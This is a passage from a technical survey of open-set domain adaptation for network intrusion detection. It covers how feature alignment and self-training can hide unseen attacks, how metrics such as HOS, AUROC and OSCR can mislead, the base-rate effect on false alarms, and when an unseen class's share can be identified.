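Suppose the target has 100,000 flows, of which 5,000 belong to unknown attacks (α = 5%), and the detector flags 1% of source records. It then flags 1,000 target flows. Even if all of these are unknown attacks, recall is at most 20%. With α = 20%, there are 20,000 unknown flows and recall cannot exceed 5%. If the unknown flows are instead spread evenly among the known ones, the detector catches 1% of them.

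Flagging more records doesn't avoid the limit, because that also raises β. To catch 90% of the unknown flows when α = 5%, the detector would have to flag at least 4.5% of source records. When α is smaller than β, the formula sets no limit on recall, but at least a fraction 1 − α/β of the alerts must be false. For example, if α = 0.1% and β = 1%, at least nine in ten alerts are false.

Alignment is imperfect in practice, and d_H, the measure of domain difference that Ganin and colleagues use, shows how much this matters. It is twice the largest gap, over all classifiers of a given type, between the share of source records and the share of target records that a classifier flags.

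 A detector of that type flags at most β + d_H/2 of the target, so the limit becomes

r ≤ (β + d_H/2)/α

Ganin and colleagues estimate d_H as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. If that classifier is right 51% of the time, close to chance, d_H is 0.04. With β = 1% and α = 5%, this raises the limit on recall from 20% to 60%. Nearly perfect alignment can therefore still allow recall on a rare attack well above β/α. Training pushes the limit towards β/α, but this ratio is not a forecast of any particular model's recall.

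A good detector of unknown attacks is also a good domain discriminator, so aligning the domains works against detection. If unknown attacks make up 20% of target records (α = 20%), a detector with full recall and a 1% false-alarm rate in both domains flags 20.8% of target records and 1% of source records. DANN trains the feature extractor to remove such differences. Reducing MMD to zero also removes them, but reducing the CORAL loss to zero may not, since distributions with equal covariances can still differ.

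Researchers in other fields share this concern. *SoDa2* (2026), which classifies hyperspectral images (which record many wavelengths of light), leaves a separate branch of the network unaligned because alignment may suppress information specific to the target.

### Self-training makes the mistakes more confident

Some adaptation methods also train on the model's own predictions for target records. With pseudo-labeling, if a model gives a botnet flow a 60% probability of being a scan, it labels the flow "scanning" and trains on that label as if it were correct. The model will then probably classify that flow, and similar botnet flows, as scanning with more confidence.

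Entropy minimisation has a similar effect without assigning a label. It reduces −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. A rule that rejects records whose highest probability is below 0.7 would catch the botnet flow before this training and miss it afterwards. The extra confidence is often justified for records from known classes, but always misplaced for those from unknown classes.

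In a recent paper, *A Domain Adaptive IoT Intrusion Detection Algorithm Based on AEC-GAT Feature Extraction*, Wang, Fan and colleagues argue that DANN confuses classes because it aligns all the data at once. They give each known class its own domain discriminator and send each target record to the discriminator for its predicted class. A botnet flow predicted to be a scan would go to the scanning discriminator, and training would make it look like an office scan.

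The method gives less weight to classes whose source and target records differ a lot, which might reduce the effect, but the weight never falls below half under its formula. Wang and colleagues did not test the method with an unknown class, so the size of the problem is unclear.

### Absorbed attacks also damage the known classes

Negative transfer occurs when adaptation makes a model perform worse than it would have without adaptation. Unknown classes can cause this by occupying parts of the representation space where known target records should be.

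Suppose the source data is office traffic that is 80% benign, 10% denial of service and 10% scanning. The target data is the building's traffic, which is 64% benign, 8% denial of service, 8% scanning and 20% botnet, and the botnet flows look like scans before alignment. The scanning region then holds 28% of target records but only 10% of source records. To match the distributions, training has to move 18% of the target records out of that region, mostly into the benign one. Since the alignment term uses no labels, it may move real scans as readily as botnet flows, and the detector then misses attacks it could recognise before.

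*Open-Set Cross-Network Node Classification via Unknown-Excluded Adversarial Graph Domain Alignment* (2025), a paper on classifying graph nodes, attributes negative transfer to DANN's use of a positive weight λ for every record. As a result, training aligns the whole target with the source, including its unknown classes.

### What experiments have measured

Saito and colleagues measured these effects on images in 2018, when they used closed-set methods as baselines for their own open-set method. They trained one network on source data alone, one with MMD and one with DANN. They fitted the same open-set classifier to each network's representations. This classifier rejected an image if no known class reached a probability of 0.1.

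The table gives average per-class accuracy on the known classes, then recall on the unknown images. The Digits figures are averages over three pairs of datasets, with digits 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as unknown. VisDA tests adaptation from computer-generated images to real ones. AlexNet and VGG are pretrained image networks. The recall figures for Office are calculated from the averages that Saito and colleagues report.

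| Experiment | Source only | MMD | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 57.7% / 65.7% | 68.8% / 58.4% | 69.4% / 15.3% |
| VisDA, AlexNet | 34.5% / 57.4% | 33.2% / 61.3% | 45.1% / 42.5% |
| VisDA, VGG | 54.9% / 38.0% | 56.0% / 44.8% | 57.8% / 41.9% |
| Office, AlexNet | 37.1% / 76% | 28.5% / 95% | 22.7% / 98% |
| Office, VGG | 63.5% / 83% | 64.2% / 87% | 64.5% / 85% |

The clearest case is the digit pair that goes from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. DANN raised accuracy on the known digits from 63.1% to 75.3%, but recall on the unknown digits fell from 10.5% to 0.7%. Roughly half the target images showed unknown digits, so the β/α limit would be about twice the source false-alarm rate. Saito and colleagues do not report that rate, so the result is consistent with the limit but does not test it.

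The other experiments are less uniform. DANN reduced unknown recall substantially in the two rows where it improved known accuracy by more than ten percentage points, as the derivation would suggest, because successful alignment removes the evidence of novelty. On Office with AlexNet, alignment seems to have failed. Known accuracy fell sharply, and the classifier rejected nearly all the unknown images along with many known ones. This negative transfer disappeared with the stronger VGG network. New classes therefore don't always harm a closed-set method in the same way, or by much.

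For intrusion data, Wang's 2026 study of industrial control systems comes close to such a test. It moved detectors between a gas system and a water system, with one attack type in the source and a different one in the target. Five models without adaptation had accuracies of 0.29 to 0.55, and the adapted method reached 0.81 to 0.87. The study has no MMD, CORAL or DANN baseline, so it cannot show how those methods handle new attacks. It also sorted traffic only into normal and malicious, which many researchers would say avoids the problem of unseen attack classes.

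### Does merging all attacks into one class avoid the problem?

If a detector only has to separate benign traffic from attacks, even a new attack has a correct label, so the error floor of α disappears. An analyst can identify the type of attack later.

Wang's results partly support this reply. The method groups records into clusters, matches each target cluster with the most similar source cluster and pulls the matched records together. A cluster of new attacks is therefore always matched with some source cluster, and in these experiments it was apparently often one of old attacks. The F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 mean that the detector caught at least two thirds of the new attacks, but Wang doesn't report recall or false alarms separately.

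Varghese and Taghiyarrenani also merged all attacks into one class and aligned pairs of datasets with MMD. Their method improved accuracy on ANDMAL2017, a dataset of Android malware traffic, when they paired it with CICIDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018. With SDN20, accuracy fell to 66.37%, below that of the model without adaptation. They suggest poor data quality and imbalanced labels as causes. Both datasets in each pair had labels during training, so the experiment does not test unseen attacks.

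The main weakness of the reply is that a new attack may look more like benign traffic than like the old attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro tested this on the corrected CICIDS2017 data with four detectors: a random forest, XGBoost (another ensemble of decision trees) and two neural networks. Zaro trained them to separate benign traffic from attacks, left one attack family at a time out of the training data, and set each threshold to flag about 1% of benign flows. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in the training data. The table shows their recall on the missing family, averaged over five runs.

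| Missing family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Merging the attack classes worked for DDoS, probably because DoS attacks remained in the training data and produce similar traffic. However, the neural networks missed nearly all DoS flows after training on DDoS. The botnet and web attack results are unreliable because each run had only 221 botnet and 32 web attack test flows. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four.

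Zaro also trained the two tree ensembles with a separate class for each known attack and let them flag low-confidence benign predictions. Compared with merging the attack classes, this lowered average recall on the missing families from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest but raised it from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost, so merging is not reliably better, even for raising an alarm. The merged versions did better on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, averaging 83.3% for the random forest and 71.0% for XGBoost, but the 1D-CNN still caught only 28.5%.

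These detectors stayed on one network and used no adaptation. Adding alignment would bring back the earlier constraint in another form, because a detector using perfectly aligned representations flags the same share of records in both domains. If 2% of source records and 20% of target records are attacks, a detector that is accurate on the source flags 2% of target records and misses at least 90% of the attacks. If the shares are reversed, it flags 20% of target records, and at least 90% of those alerts are false. The company could rebalance its office data to match the building's share of malicious traffic, but it doesn't know that share without labels.

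## How is success measured when some classes are unknown?

Overall accuracy can hide a detector's failure on new attacks, so researchers score the known and unknown classes separately and then combine the results. The formula matters because the same detector can score 87% on one common measure and 18% on another.

### Known accuracy, unknown recall and their averages

Papers on open-set domain adaptation usually report some of four numbers, all computed on target records at a fixed threshold. OS* is the average accuracy over the K known classes, with every class counting equally. UNK is recall on unknown records, meaning the share that the detector labels "unknown". OS treats "unknown" as one more class:

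OS = (K · OS* + UNK) / (K + 1)

HOS, also called the H-score, is the harmonic mean of OS* and UNK:

HOS = 2 · OS* · UNK / (OS* + UNK)

Suppose a detector averages 95% on ten known classes but recognises only 10% of unknown records. Its OS is (10 × 95 + 10)/11 = 87.3%, but its HOS is (2 × 95 × 10)/105 = 18.1%. OS is high because the unknown class gets one eleventh of the weight, however many records it contains. With the same accuracies, OS would be 73.8% for three known classes and 91.7% for 25, while HOS would stay at 18.1%.

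Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, proposed HOS for this reason. They reran the universal adaptation method of You and colleagues on Office-Home, which contains images of 65 kinds of object, 25 of them known. The method averaged 75.2% on the known classes but recognised practically none of the unknown images, so its OS was about 72% and its HOS was 0.1%.

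UNK alone has the opposite weakness, because a detector can raise it by rejecting everything. *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* (Jang, Na and colleagues, 2022) compared eight methods on VisDA using the same pretrained network. The method with the highest unknown recall, 88.0%, had an OS* of only 13.4% and an HOS of 23.3%.

HOS can also mislead, particularly when researchers average it over several pairs of domains. One method in the comparison by Bucci and colleagues averaged an HOS of 71.9% over six pairs, but recognised only 13.6% of the unknown images on one of them.

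A more serious problem for security is that benign traffic counts as just one of the K classes. Suppose there are ten known classes, and a change to the detector makes it reject 1.1% of benign flows instead of 0.1%. OS* falls by only 0.1 percentage points, and HOS hardly moves. But on a network with a million benign flows a day, false alerts rise from 1,000 to 11,000 a day.

### Scores that cover every threshold

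Other measures avoid choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on unknown records against the false-alarm rate β as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random unknown record gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *OpenAUC* (2022) points out that AUROC ignores accuracy on the known classes. If botnet flows are the unknown class, a detector that separates them perfectly from known traffic has an AUROC of 1 even if it labels every scan as a denial-of-service attack.

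AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of "unknown" alerts that are correct. A detector that guesses at random scores about α, the share of records that are unknown, so AUPRC is hard to compare between datasets where that share differs.

The same is true when a detector only separates attacks from benign traffic, as in *Cross-Protocol Domain Gap in Internet of Things Intrusion and Anomaly Detection* (Jin, 2026). Jin trained models on internet traffic and tested them on Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio protocol for small devices. On one Bluetooth recording, DANN had an AUROC of 0.497, which is no better than random guessing. Its average precision (an estimate of AUPRC) was still 0.713, because attacks made up 71.4% of the recording.

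A larger area under the curve also doesn't guarantee better performance at the threshold someone will use. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) examined precision-recall curves from an advertising competition and found that the algorithm with the largest area was the best at almost no level of recall.

They proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve instead. For each threshold θ, it plots two quantities:

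- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known records that receive the right class with a probability above θ
- the "false positive rate", which is the share of unknown records that receive any known class with a probability of at least θ

The second quantity is one minus unknown recall and is unrelated to β. In security papers, "false positive" usually means a false alarm, which is nearly the opposite mistake, so readers have to check how each paper uses the term.

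OSCR can reveal failures at strict thresholds. In one experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and used Devanagari characters as unknowns. An ordinary network classified 90.1% of the digits correctly at a threshold that let through 10% of the unknown characters, but only 7.8% at a threshold that let through 1%. A network trained with additional examples to reject classified 97.9% and 96.6% of the digits correctly at the same two rates.

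Some researchers reduce the OSCR curve to the area under it. *OpenAUC* shows that a generalised version of this area is the probability that a random known record gets the right class and also ranks as less novel than a random unknown one, so it accounts for the known classes, which AUROC neglects. However, *GHOST* (2025) points out that the area combines all possible thresholds, whereas a working system uses one. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) also reports that some methods give so many records the maximum probability of 1 that no threshold can produce a low false positive rate.

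### Rare attacks and false alerts

None of these measures except AUPRC depends on how common the unknown attacks are, but an analyst's workload does. If the detector has recall r on unknown records and a false-alarm rate βₜ on known-class records in the target, the share of its "unknown" alerts that are correct is

precision = rα / (rα + βₜ(1 − α))

*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) uses the same formula for attacks in general. The formula's predictions were within 0.1 percentage points of the results of tests on data resampled to the chosen attack rate.

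In the earlier example, 100 of the building's million daily flows came from the botnet. With 90% recall instead of 100%, and the same 1% false-alarm rate, a detector produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Its AUROC would still be about 0.945, if straight lines through this one operating point are a fair approximation of the ROC curve. For half of its alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 known flows.

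The table shows the same detector with different unknown shares.

| Unknown share (α) | True alerts per million flows | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 64.7% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 95.7% |

Openness is 0.25 in every row because each row has three known classes and one new attack. It measures the variety of classes in a benchmark, which may affect the benchmark's difficulty, but it does not indicate how many alerts will be false.

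Openness and the unknown share often change together in experiments, which makes their effects hard to separate. Bucci and colleagues raised openness on Office-Home from 0.62 to 0.92 by reducing the known classes from 25 to five, and two competing methods became worse at recognising unknown images. But turning known classes into unknown ones also raises the unknown share, α, which can affect results by itself. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) reports that many methods struggle when α is small.

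Axelsson (2000) illustrated the base-rate problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a hypothetical small installation that has a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce this only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a detector. He assumed that analysts could tolerate at most about half of their alarms being false, based on studies of power stations, factories and ships, because nobody had tested this on intrusion analysts.

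*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in detectors of attacks on AI agents. When attacks made up 2% of cases, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on which benign cases were in the test, since several detectors flagged difficult benign cases more often than ordinary ones.

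### Raising an alarm and naming the attack

UNK counts an unknown attack as missed unless the detector labels it "unknown". Suppose two detectors each label 100 of 1,000 botnet flows "unknown". The first labels 800 of the rest as scanning and 100 as benign, while the second labels all 900 as benign. UNK is 10% for both, but the first raises an alert for 90% of the flows and the second for only 10%.

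The reverse happens when a detector merges all attacks into one class, since it can raise an alert without recognising the attack as new. A paper should therefore report separately how well a detector separates attacks from benign traffic and how well it names them. It should also report false alarms by type, because β combines benign flows and known attacks that are wrongly flagged as unknown, and only the benign flows waste an investigation on harmless traffic.

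Averages that weight every record equally can hide failures on smaller classes. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* reports a tree model with 94.26% accuracy on Edge-IIoTset. The model missed almost 30% of denial-of-service windows, which are short stretches of traffic (14,932 of 50,571), but its accuracy stayed high because benign windows were nearly five times as common. The correct classification rate in OSCR is also an average over records, and *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) warns that it can be biased when known classes differ in size. On most networks, it would mainly measure accuracy on benign traffic.

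Weighting every class equally lets a single mistake on a tiny class such as Heartbleed noticeably change the result. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, caution that one of the two kinds of average overestimates small classes and the other underestimates them. Reporting recall for each class, along with its number of records, is safer.

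The same question arises for precision when researchers combine results from several networks. If a detector sends only one alert on one network, which is correct, and 1,000 alerts on another, of which ten are correct, its average precision is 50.5%. Pooling the alerts before calculating precision gives 1.1%. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detection studies, distinguishes these two calculations and notes that precision is undefined when a detector sends no alerts.

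### Choosing thresholds and settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the weight on alignment and the number of training rounds, and most need a rejection threshold. In unsupervised adaptation, there are no target labels to use in choosing them.

A threshold chosen on source data may not transfer to the target domain. In one run, Jin set thresholds to flag 1% of benign source traffic and applied them to Bluetooth traffic. An unadapted neural network then flagged all the benign Bluetooth traffic, and DANN flagged 68.4% of it.

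Choosing the threshold that maximised F1 on the source also gave a misleading result. The unadapted network scored an F1 of 0.735 on the target, against 0.613 for DANN. But 58.1% of the target windows were attacks, so a detector that labelled every window an attack would also score 0.735. Jin found that in at least one run the network labelled almost every window an attack.

Choosing settings with target labels improves scores but uses information the method is not supposed to have. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) says that most of the papers it discusses do this when choosing which saved version of a model to report. Open-set evaluations can also leak labels through the rejection threshold. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* describes researchers who tune this threshold on the test set and often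 report only the highest F1.

Researchers have proposed label-free scores, called validators, to replace target accuracy. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) considers validators based on MMD, CORAL, entropy and clustering, among others. When the target has unknown classes, validators based on MMD or entropy carry the same risks as training on those quantities, because a model may score higher if it hides the new attack among known classes or confidently assigns it to one of them.

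*Tune it the Right Way* (2021) instead scores how well the target records cluster. This seems less likely to penalise a model that keeps the botnet separate, though a tight cluster of botnet flows labelled as scanning could also score well.

Jin tested a rule that chooses, among models with nearly the best source performance, the one whose domain discriminator performs closest to chance. Over three runs, the rule raised DANN's average AUROC from 0.492 to 0.545, close to the 0.552 that Jin got by choosing with target labels. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the gain in AUROC was not statistically significant over 20 runs. DANN also had an AUROC of 0.620 without the rule in the paper's main comparison, and the difference between that and 0.492 is larger than the gain. Both domains had only benign and attack labels, so the experiment doesn't show how the rule would affect an unknown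 class.

A researcher could also hide one source attack class during training and choose the settings that detect it best. This uses no target labels, but the hidden class comes from the source network, not the target, and may be easier or harder to detect than the real unknown attacks. *Tune it the Right Way* accepts that a small set of target labels may be reasonable when a method is too hard to tune without them. The comparison should then include other methods that use the same labels.

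It is unclear how much tuning inflates published open-set results. Bucci and colleagues reran three methods with the original code and published settings, and got OS scores 1.3 to 4.9 percentage points below the published figures. They don't attribute the gap to target labels, and random variation or missing details could also explain it. Careless evaluation is not rare in security research. Arp and colleagues found at least three of ten common evaluation pitfalls in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences.

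### Splitting by record, time or capture

The simplest way to split a dataset is to assign records to training and test sets at random. But one attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in each set. A split by time puts earlier traffic in the training set and later traffic in the test set. A split by capture keeps each recording entirely in one set. Both are closer to real use, because a company cannot train on future traffic. Arp and colleagues call the use of future data "temporal snooping" and report that it has led several malware studies to overestimate how well their detectors work.

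Jin measured how much the data split affects AUROC. The table shows the average over three runs on Bluetooth traffic, first on randomly chosen windows and then on an entire held-out capture.

| Model | Random windows | Held-out capture |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.683 | 0.670 |
| Random forest | 0.758 | 0.593 |
| XGBoost | 0.711 | 0.490 |
| Neural network, no adaptation | 0.590 | 0.501 |
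| DANN | 0.620 | 0.497 |

The random forest lost most of its advantage over guessing, and DANN lost all of it. Leakage from the target probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the first four models never trained on Bluetooth traffic. The test sets also differed. The random windows came from three captures, two of them entirely benign, so a model could rank attacks highly just by responding to differences between recordings. The held-out capture was the only one with both benign and attack traffic, so testing on it removes that shortcut but makes the result depend on a single recording.

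Open-set adaptation trains on unlabelled target data, so evaluators must also choose whether to test on those same records or on later ones. Bucci and colleagues describe a setting in which the method classifies the same unlabelled target records it trains on. This suits a company searching traffic it has already recorded, but a company that wants to detect attacks as they happen needs a test on later traffic. If the botnet appears only after adaptation, the training data contain no botnet flows, and the problem becomes closer to open-set recognition.

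The choice of held-out classes can affect results as much as the split does, and it changed recall greatly in Zaro's experiments. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) tested methods on four selections of held-out signal types, and every comparison method did very badly on at least one.

### What a result must report

A reader can interpret an open-set result on security data if the paper gives:

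- the mapping between source and target labels, the unknown classes, and the unknown share α in both the adaptation data and the test data
- OS* and UNK separately, with recall and the number of records for every class
- the false-alarm rate on benign target traffic, from the same detector, threshold and test records as the recall, a condition that *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) sets for any useful comparison
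- the number of unknown attacks labelled "unknown", labelled as a known attack and labelled benign
- the expected precision at a realistic unknown share
- how the researchers chose the threshold, settings and final model, and whether they used any target labels to do so
- whether they split the data by record, time or capture, and whether the method adapted to the test records themselves
- the number of runs and how much the results varied between them

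## When can an unseen class be identified at all?

Even with unlimited unlabelled traffic from the building, a company might still be unable to tell whether that traffic contains a new attack. Suppose a detector records only whether a flow arrives at irregular times (cell A) or at fixed intervals (cell B), and benign traffic is the only known class. In the office, half of the benign flows fall in A and half in B. In the building, 25% of all flows fall in A and 75% in B.

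Benign traffic may look the same in both places, with half of the building's flows coming from a botnet that contacts its server at fixed intervals. The benign flows then put 25% of the traffic in each cell, and the botnet adds 50% to B. Alternatively, there may be no botnet, and thermostats may have made benign traffic more regular. The unknown share α is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the unlabelled data are identical, so no algorithm can use them to tell the two cases apart.

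Ruling out any change in benign traffic still leaves α open. If benign flows make up a share κ of the building's traffic, they put κ/2 in cell A, which holds only 25%. So κ is at most 0.5, and every α from 0.5 to 1 fits the data:

| α | Benign flows in A and B | New flows in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% and 25% | 0% and 50% |
| 0.8 | 10% and 10% | 15% and 65% |
| 1 | 0% and 0% | 25% and 75% |

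The company could determine α if it knew from an outside source that the botnet never produces irregular flows. Everything in A would then be benign, so α would have to be 0.5.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with unlimited data. Whether α is identifiable depends on how the known classes may change and where the new class may lie.

### When only the class proportions change

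*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) assumes that each known class y has the same feature distribution in both domains, so pₛ(x | y) = pₜ(x | y). The proportions of the known classes may change, and one new class may appear. In the running example, a scan in the building would produce the same kinds of flow record as a scan in the office, but scans could be more common in one place than in the other.

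Under this assumption, finding the class proportions solves the whole problem. Subtracting the known classes from the target distribution leaves the new class:

pₜ(x | new) = [pₜ(x) − Σⱼ pₜ(y = j) · pₛ(x | y = j)] / α

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any record x belongs to each class. Garg and colleagues study three conditions for finding the proportions:

- Weak positivity requires a set of inputs where the new class never occurs. Within that set, no known class's distribution may be a weighted combination of the others.
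- Strong positivity requires each known class to have some inputs that it alone produces, so that neither the new class nor any other known class occurs there.
- Separability requires the new class to be absent from every input that occurs in the source. Again, no known class's distribution may be a combination of the others.

Weak positivity is necessary whenever all classes are present in the target. If the new class could occur anywhere, one could relabel a few known records as new and still fit the data, as in the table above. If two known classes had identical distributions, one could not tell from the data how many records belonged to each.

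But weak positivity isn't sufficient. Garg and colleagues give an example with two known classes and five possible inputs, in which two values of α fit the same data:

| Input | Known class 1 | Known class 2 | Target | New class if α = 0.40 | New class if α = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 17.0% | 0% |
| x₂ | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 6.75% | 0% |
| x₃ | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
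| x₄ | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| x₅ | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 76.25% | 98.4% |

With α = 0.40, each known class makes up 30% of the target, and the new class never produces x₃ or x₄. With α = 0.31, the known classes make up 19% and 50%, and the new class never produces x₁ or x₂. Both solutions satisfy weak positivity. A researcher who knows that the new class is absent somewhere, but not where, cannot choose between them. (The paper prints 0.0645 for x₃ in the last column. The figure should be 0.00645, or the column would add up to more than 1.)

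Strong positivity and separability are each sufficient to identify an unseen class. Under strong positivity, the share of known class j in the target is the smallest value of pₜ(x) / pₛ(x | y = j) over the inputs that class j produces. Other classes can only add records to an input, so the ratio is lowest where class j is alone. In the two-cell example, the ratio for benign traffic is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 in A and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in B. If A contains no botnet traffic, benign traffic makes up half of the target.

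Under separability, the target distribution within the source's region is a weighted sum of only the known classes' distributions. Solving a set of linear equations gives the weights.

Garg and colleagues also found a four-input example in which weak positivity leaves only one valid solution, so neither of the stronger conditions is necessary. They leave the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions as an open problem.

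### Positive-unlabelled learning and PULSE

Positive-unlabelled learning starts with labelled examples of one class, called positive, and an unlabelled mixture of that class and everything else. The learner estimates the positive share of the mixture and trains a classifier to pick out the positives. The two-cell example is a positive-unlabelled problem with benign traffic as the positive class.

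Under strong positivity, a problem with K known classes splits into K positive-unlabelled problems. The learner treats scans as positive and all other traffic in the building as negative, then does the same for denial of service and for benign traffic. The remaining share of the traffic belongs to the new class.

This works badly with many classes because such methods tend to overestimate the positive share. If the true α is 0.12 and a method overestimates the share of each of ten known classes by one percentage point, its estimate of α is 0.02.

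Garg and colleagues designed PULSE to avoid adding up these errors. It has six steps:

1. Split the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data into training and validation sets.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the K source classes.
3. Estimate the relative proportions of the known classes in the target. For each class, PULSE looks for a score above which nearly all records belong to that class. If 40% of office scans score above 0.95 for "scanning" and 2% of the building's flows do, scans make up about 0.02/0.40 = 5% of the building's traffic. PULSE then rescales the K estimates to add up to 1, so an overestimate common to all the classes cancels out.
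4. Resample the source data to match these proportions. The target is now a mixture of the resampled source and the new class, which makes a single positive-unlabelled problem.
5. Train a discriminator to separate the resampled source from the new class. After some initial training on all target records, PULSE estimates α, sets aside the fraction 1 − α of target records that look most like the source, and trains on the rest as examples of the new class. It repeats this until training settles. Without this filtering, a large network could memorise the known records in the target and label them new.
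6. Combine the two models. If the discriminator gives a record a probability d(x) of being known, "unknown" gets 1 − d(x), and the classifier from step 2, corrected for the new proportions, divides d(x) among the known classes.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text and biological measurements. For two of the image datasets, the table shows overall accuracy, recall on the new class and the absolute error in the estimate of α. Here the domain discriminator itself detects new records.

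| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.1% / none / none | 46.6% / none / none |
| Open-set method of Saito and colleagues | 63.1% / 42.0% / 0.162 | 36.1% / 81.6% / 0.41 |
| Domain discriminator | 47.4% / 30.6% / 0.331 | 45.8% / 39.1% / 0.046 |
| K separate problems | 83.6% / 98.9% / 0.036 | 36.3% / 99.1% / 0.298 |
| PULSE | 86.1% / 88.4% / 0.008 | 63.4% / 63.5% / 0.078 |

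Solving K separate problems gave nearly perfect recall on CIFAR-100 because the method rejected so many images that it classified only 22.6% of the known ones correctly. PULSE had the highest overall accuracy on all seven datasets, although the domain discriminator estimated α more accurately on CIFAR-100.

The table leaves out accuracy on the known classes because the published figures are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, PULSE has 91.8% accuracy on known images and 88.4% recall on new ones, but its overall accuracy is lower than both. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so the known-class figure probably excludes known images that PULSE rejected as new.

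The dataset closest in form to flow records is Tabula Muris, a table of biological measurements. On it, PULSE reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for Saito and colleagues' method. PULSE's error in α was 0.058, compared with 0.307 for solving K separate problems.

These tests suited PULSE. Garg and colleagues split each known class at random between source and target, so the class looked the same in both, as PULSE assumes. They ran the competing methods with default settings, some of which improved when the researchers changed a rejection threshold or removed the alignment loss. New classes made up 22% to 64% of the target, so the results are weak evidence about rare attacks.

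The assumption is doubtful for a new network. Benign traffic is a mixture of many activities, and its distribution changes when the mixture does. If employees browse less and hold more video calls, the distribution of benign flow records shifts, even if browsing and video calls each look the same as before. The company could label each activity as a separate class, but few datasets have such labels, and relabelling office traffic would not help with devices the office lacks, such as thermostats.

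### When the known classes change too

Chaudhari and colleagues allow such changes (background shifts) and prove that strong positivity is then not enough. For any algorithm, some problem satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier, yet the algorithm's expected error on it is at least 50%.

Their proof uses two known classes and four possible inputs, where ε is a small positive number:

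| Input | Source class 1 | Source class 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 − ε | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | ε | 0.5 |
| State 4 | ε | 0 | 0.5 |

In one version of the problem, the target's known records are all in state 3 and the new class is in state 4. In the other version, they swap places. Strong positivity holds in both because states 1 and 2 each belong to one known class and never contain the new class. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are also the same in both. A classifier with a 10% error in one version has a 90% error in the other, so no algorithm can do better than chance in both.

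Chaudhari and colleagues make the new class identifiable by assuming that it is separable from the known classes and that the target's known records stay within the source's support (the set of inputs that occur in the source). Known records may become much more or less common within that set. If both assumptions hold, any target record outside the source's support belongs to the new class, and every other target record belongs to a known class.

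The new class must be separable from the source data as well as from the target's known records. In the four-state example, a classifier can separate the new class from the target's known records without error, and those records stay within the source's support. The new class still cannot be identified, because a little source data also falls in its state.

In the two-cell example, the two sets of assumptions give different answers, and both fit the data perfectly. If benign traffic hasn't changed and the botnet never appears in A, α is 0.5. If benign traffic may change but the botnet must lie outside everything seen in the office, α is 0, because office traffic occurs in both cells.

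More detailed features might split cell B into one part that contains office traffic and another that contains only botnet traffic. But they would also make it easier to tell thermostats from office computers. Adding features therefore makes separability more plausible and support overlap less plausible.

### The CoLOR rule

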